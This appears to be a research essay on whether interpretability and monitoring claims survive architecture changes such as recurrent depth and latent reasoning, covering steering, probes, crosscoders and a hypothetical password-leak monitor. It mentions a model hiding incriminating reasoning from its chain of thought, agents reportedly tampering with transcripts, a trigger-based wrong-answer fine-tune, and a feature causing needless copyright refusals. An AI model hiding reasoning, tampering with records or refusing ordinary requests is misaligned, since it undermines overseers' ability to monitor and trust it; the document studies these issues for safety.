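Low depth limits how much reasoning a model can do out of sight, but it doesn't make the visible text honest or even legible. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text, even if later training garbles the chain of thought. "We can read the model's reasoning" therefore combines two claims, that long reasoning goes through the text and that the text means what it appears to mean, and low depth supports only the first.

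OpenAI's Astra model made this a practical question. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) covers reports that the technique is "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

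That reply could be true even if the change was large. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They think the extra depth may be why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, though the cause is unclear. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether repeated layers have anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

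Models that reason in hidden states instead of text would weaken the claim much more. A model that feeds its hidden state back to itself for a thousand steps gets a thousand times the depth of a single pass. The hidden state also holds far more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a state of 2,560 numbers. Such models may still be readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one model with continuous hidden states keeps most of the transparency of ordinary chains of thought, but adds that this "need not apply in future latent reasoning models".

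### Which tools work on recurrent models

The first systematic evidence on methods comes from Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, who tried three tools on Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours relevant to safety, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. They averaged the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over answers that show the behaviour and over answers that don't, and took the difference:

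$$v_\ell=\mathbb E\big[h_\ell\mid\text{behaviour}\big]-\mathbb E\big[h_\ell\mid\text{no behaviour}\big].$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ while the model answered changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model.

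Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. They built a vector by contrasting "Use French" with "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the answer. The model then wrote its story in French. Steering the activations and the state together had less effect than the sum of the two separately, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

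The second tool, the tuned lens, is a set of trained maps that turn each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers, but in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the input token. This happened because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output predictions, a design choice separate from its recurrence.

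Their third experiment concerned knowledge that a model doesn't report. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correctly when Alice did. They then tested whether probes trained on easy questions with Alice could identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

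| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. In Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but 0.49 on modular arithmetic. The transformer's probe did little better on modular arithmetic, at 0.55. Detectors meant to flag the Bob prompts as unusual worked slightly worse in Mamba than in the transformer.

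The tools transferred, along with some of their weaknesses. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit-based methods, and researchers who later tried knockout and patching on Mamba had to adapt them to its convolution and state.

A tool can also keep working in a new architecture for a different reason. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that vectors for steering refusal act mainly on what attention heads copy, and hardly at all on where the heads attend. Freezing all attention scores during steering reduced its performance by only 8.83%. Mamba has no attention scores to freeze, so the closest experiment would hold $B$, $C$ and the decay at their unsteered values and let the steering vector change only what enters the state. Without such a test, the success of steering in Mamba supports the claim that the method works there, but not the same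 explanation of why it works.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, designed a steering method for recurrent models. They identified layer 20 of a small Mamba as a bottleneck, then multiplied 435 of the 768 activation subspaces there by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks using the same procedure.

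Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The average gain reported for Mamba is 23.32%, but the largest is 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. In the paper's check of which layer to steer, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy at its baseline of 72.5%. The benchmarks measure performance on ordinary tasks, so even a well-supported gain would not show that the method can steer a recurrent model away from harmful behaviour.

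### Comparing the contents of two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken's method can help researchers find out which content claims to re-examine in a new model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It learns one dictionary of features, and each shared feature has a direction in both models. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Their training objective, apart from an auxiliary term, is

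$$\big\|X^A-\hat X^A_{A\cup S}\big\|^2+\big\|X^B-\hat X^B_{B\cup S}\big\|^2 .$$

Here $X^A$ and $X^B$ are the activations of models A and B. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared set $S$.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The features they found included these:

| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
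|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | Propaganda-like text about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer where the model had refused |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Assertions of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts at protected text, mostly invented |

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations. They steered one model with the feature and the other with the mapped version, and a language model rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, and all three features got the maximum of 5. Steering on 30 prompts then changed the expected behaviour strongly in one model and hardly at all in the other.

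The search is less reliable than these examples suggest. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder from three random starts, they found the Communist Party feature in all three runs but the American one in only two. Most features in the reserved sets didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests.

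An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. As they point out, Llama may represent alignment with the Communist Party even though it has no direction that corresponds to Qwen's under a linear map. So an auditor who fails to find a known deception feature in a new model can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

Shared features can save work, however. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared part of the dictionary, and produced very similar sycophancy in Qwen. The result is encouraging for content claims, but all four of their models are transformers, so it doesn't test a move to a recurrent architecture.

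### A password, two heads and a conversion

Suppose the company with the password monitor has established that passwords reach its transformer's output only through two attention heads, one in layer 14 and one in layer 20. The score is the logit of the real password minus that of a substitute. It is 10 on the original document and −10 when the substitute takes the password's place. When the engineers make the substitution but hold the two heads at their original values, the score is 9.8, so

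$$r=\frac{9.8-(-10)}{10-(-10)}=0.99.$$

The company then converts the model by replacing the attention in layer 14 and many other layers with recurrent layers, but it keeps the softmax attention in layer 20. The new model answers every test question as before.

The engineers can't state the old claim about the new model, because the head in layer 14 no longer exists. They might rewrite the claim to name the whole recurrent layer instead. Suppose they hold that layer and the layer-20 head at their original values, and the score is now 2. Then $r$ is 0.6, and 40% of the password's effect travels by routes that the claim rules out. Every recurrent layer, including those after layer 20, has read the password into its own state.

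Alternatively, the new layer 14 might do nothing, like the unused linear path in some converted models, and the password might travel entirely through the remaining softmax layers. A probe attached to layer 14 would then be monitoring a component that has no effect.

The engineers also can't assume that the replacement attends where the old head did. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (2025) analyses mismatches between softmax and linear attention by layer and by head, and a good average match could hide a poor one in the head that matters. Pasting in the old pattern isn't a solution either, since Mamba's performance collapsed in the experiments of *Attention Bridge* when a transformer's attention was put directly into it.

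To re-establish the claim, the engineers would have to do the following:

1. Ask for passwords in documents of every length and format the model will meet, including lengths beyond any attention window.
2. Find where each layer takes the password in, by swapping activations at its position and at the next few, before and after any convolution.
3. Choose the components that now seem to carry the password, and measure $r$ with those held fixed.
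4. Disable these components and check whether the answer returns by another route, especially through recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer.
5. Swap the recurrent states between documents, to see whether they carry the password itself or only the information about what to look up, as the address block transplanted between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 does.
6. Measure how many leaks the monitor misses on the new model, and how many false alarms it raises.
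7. Repeat all of this after any further training.

The swap in test 5 can show that part of the old claim still holds. If the states carry only the address, the password may still reach the output through attention alone, even though attention can't locate it without the recurrent layers.

### What it costs to establish a claim again

Optimists can reply that most of this work takes little effort because the tools already exist. Paulo and colleagues used steering and probes on Mamba with few changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that bounds the opaque serial depth of a new architecture in a few seconds, a calculation that can take hours by hand. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the manual ones, which is close enough to detect a tenfold increase. A company that changes architecture could continue after retraining its probes and rerunning its tests.

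This argument holds up well for behavioural and content claims but is weaker for pathway claims, because a working tool makes each test easier without showing that the engineers have tested every route. A tool that works in general may also fail on behaviours that matter for safety, as the weak results for refusal and sycophancy illustrate.

The case for caution is strongest if a model might exploit a pathway that nobody monitors. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a misaligned model that can do a lot of hidden serial reasoning could be motivated to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. They compare this to the AI agents in the 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Citing the evaluator METR, they write that those agents were motivated to tamper with their transcripts. A pathway claim that holds on ordinary inputs would offer little protection against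 such a model.

Circuits also differ between two sizes of one model, and further training can move them, which is a reason to retest safety claims after those changes as well as after a change of architecture. One could object that this much caution would rule out too much, since companies release new versions all the time, but that doesn't justify skipping the tests when the architecture changes.

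The engineers would do better to rely on pathway claims less often. They could scan the model's output for passwords before anyone sees it, which works on any architecture. They could also train a probe on the new model to detect when it is about to repeat a password, which requires only a content claim and might give an earlier warning. But if they plan to prevent leaks by switching off two heads, they need to know that no other route exists, and they must run the whole list of tests after every conversion.
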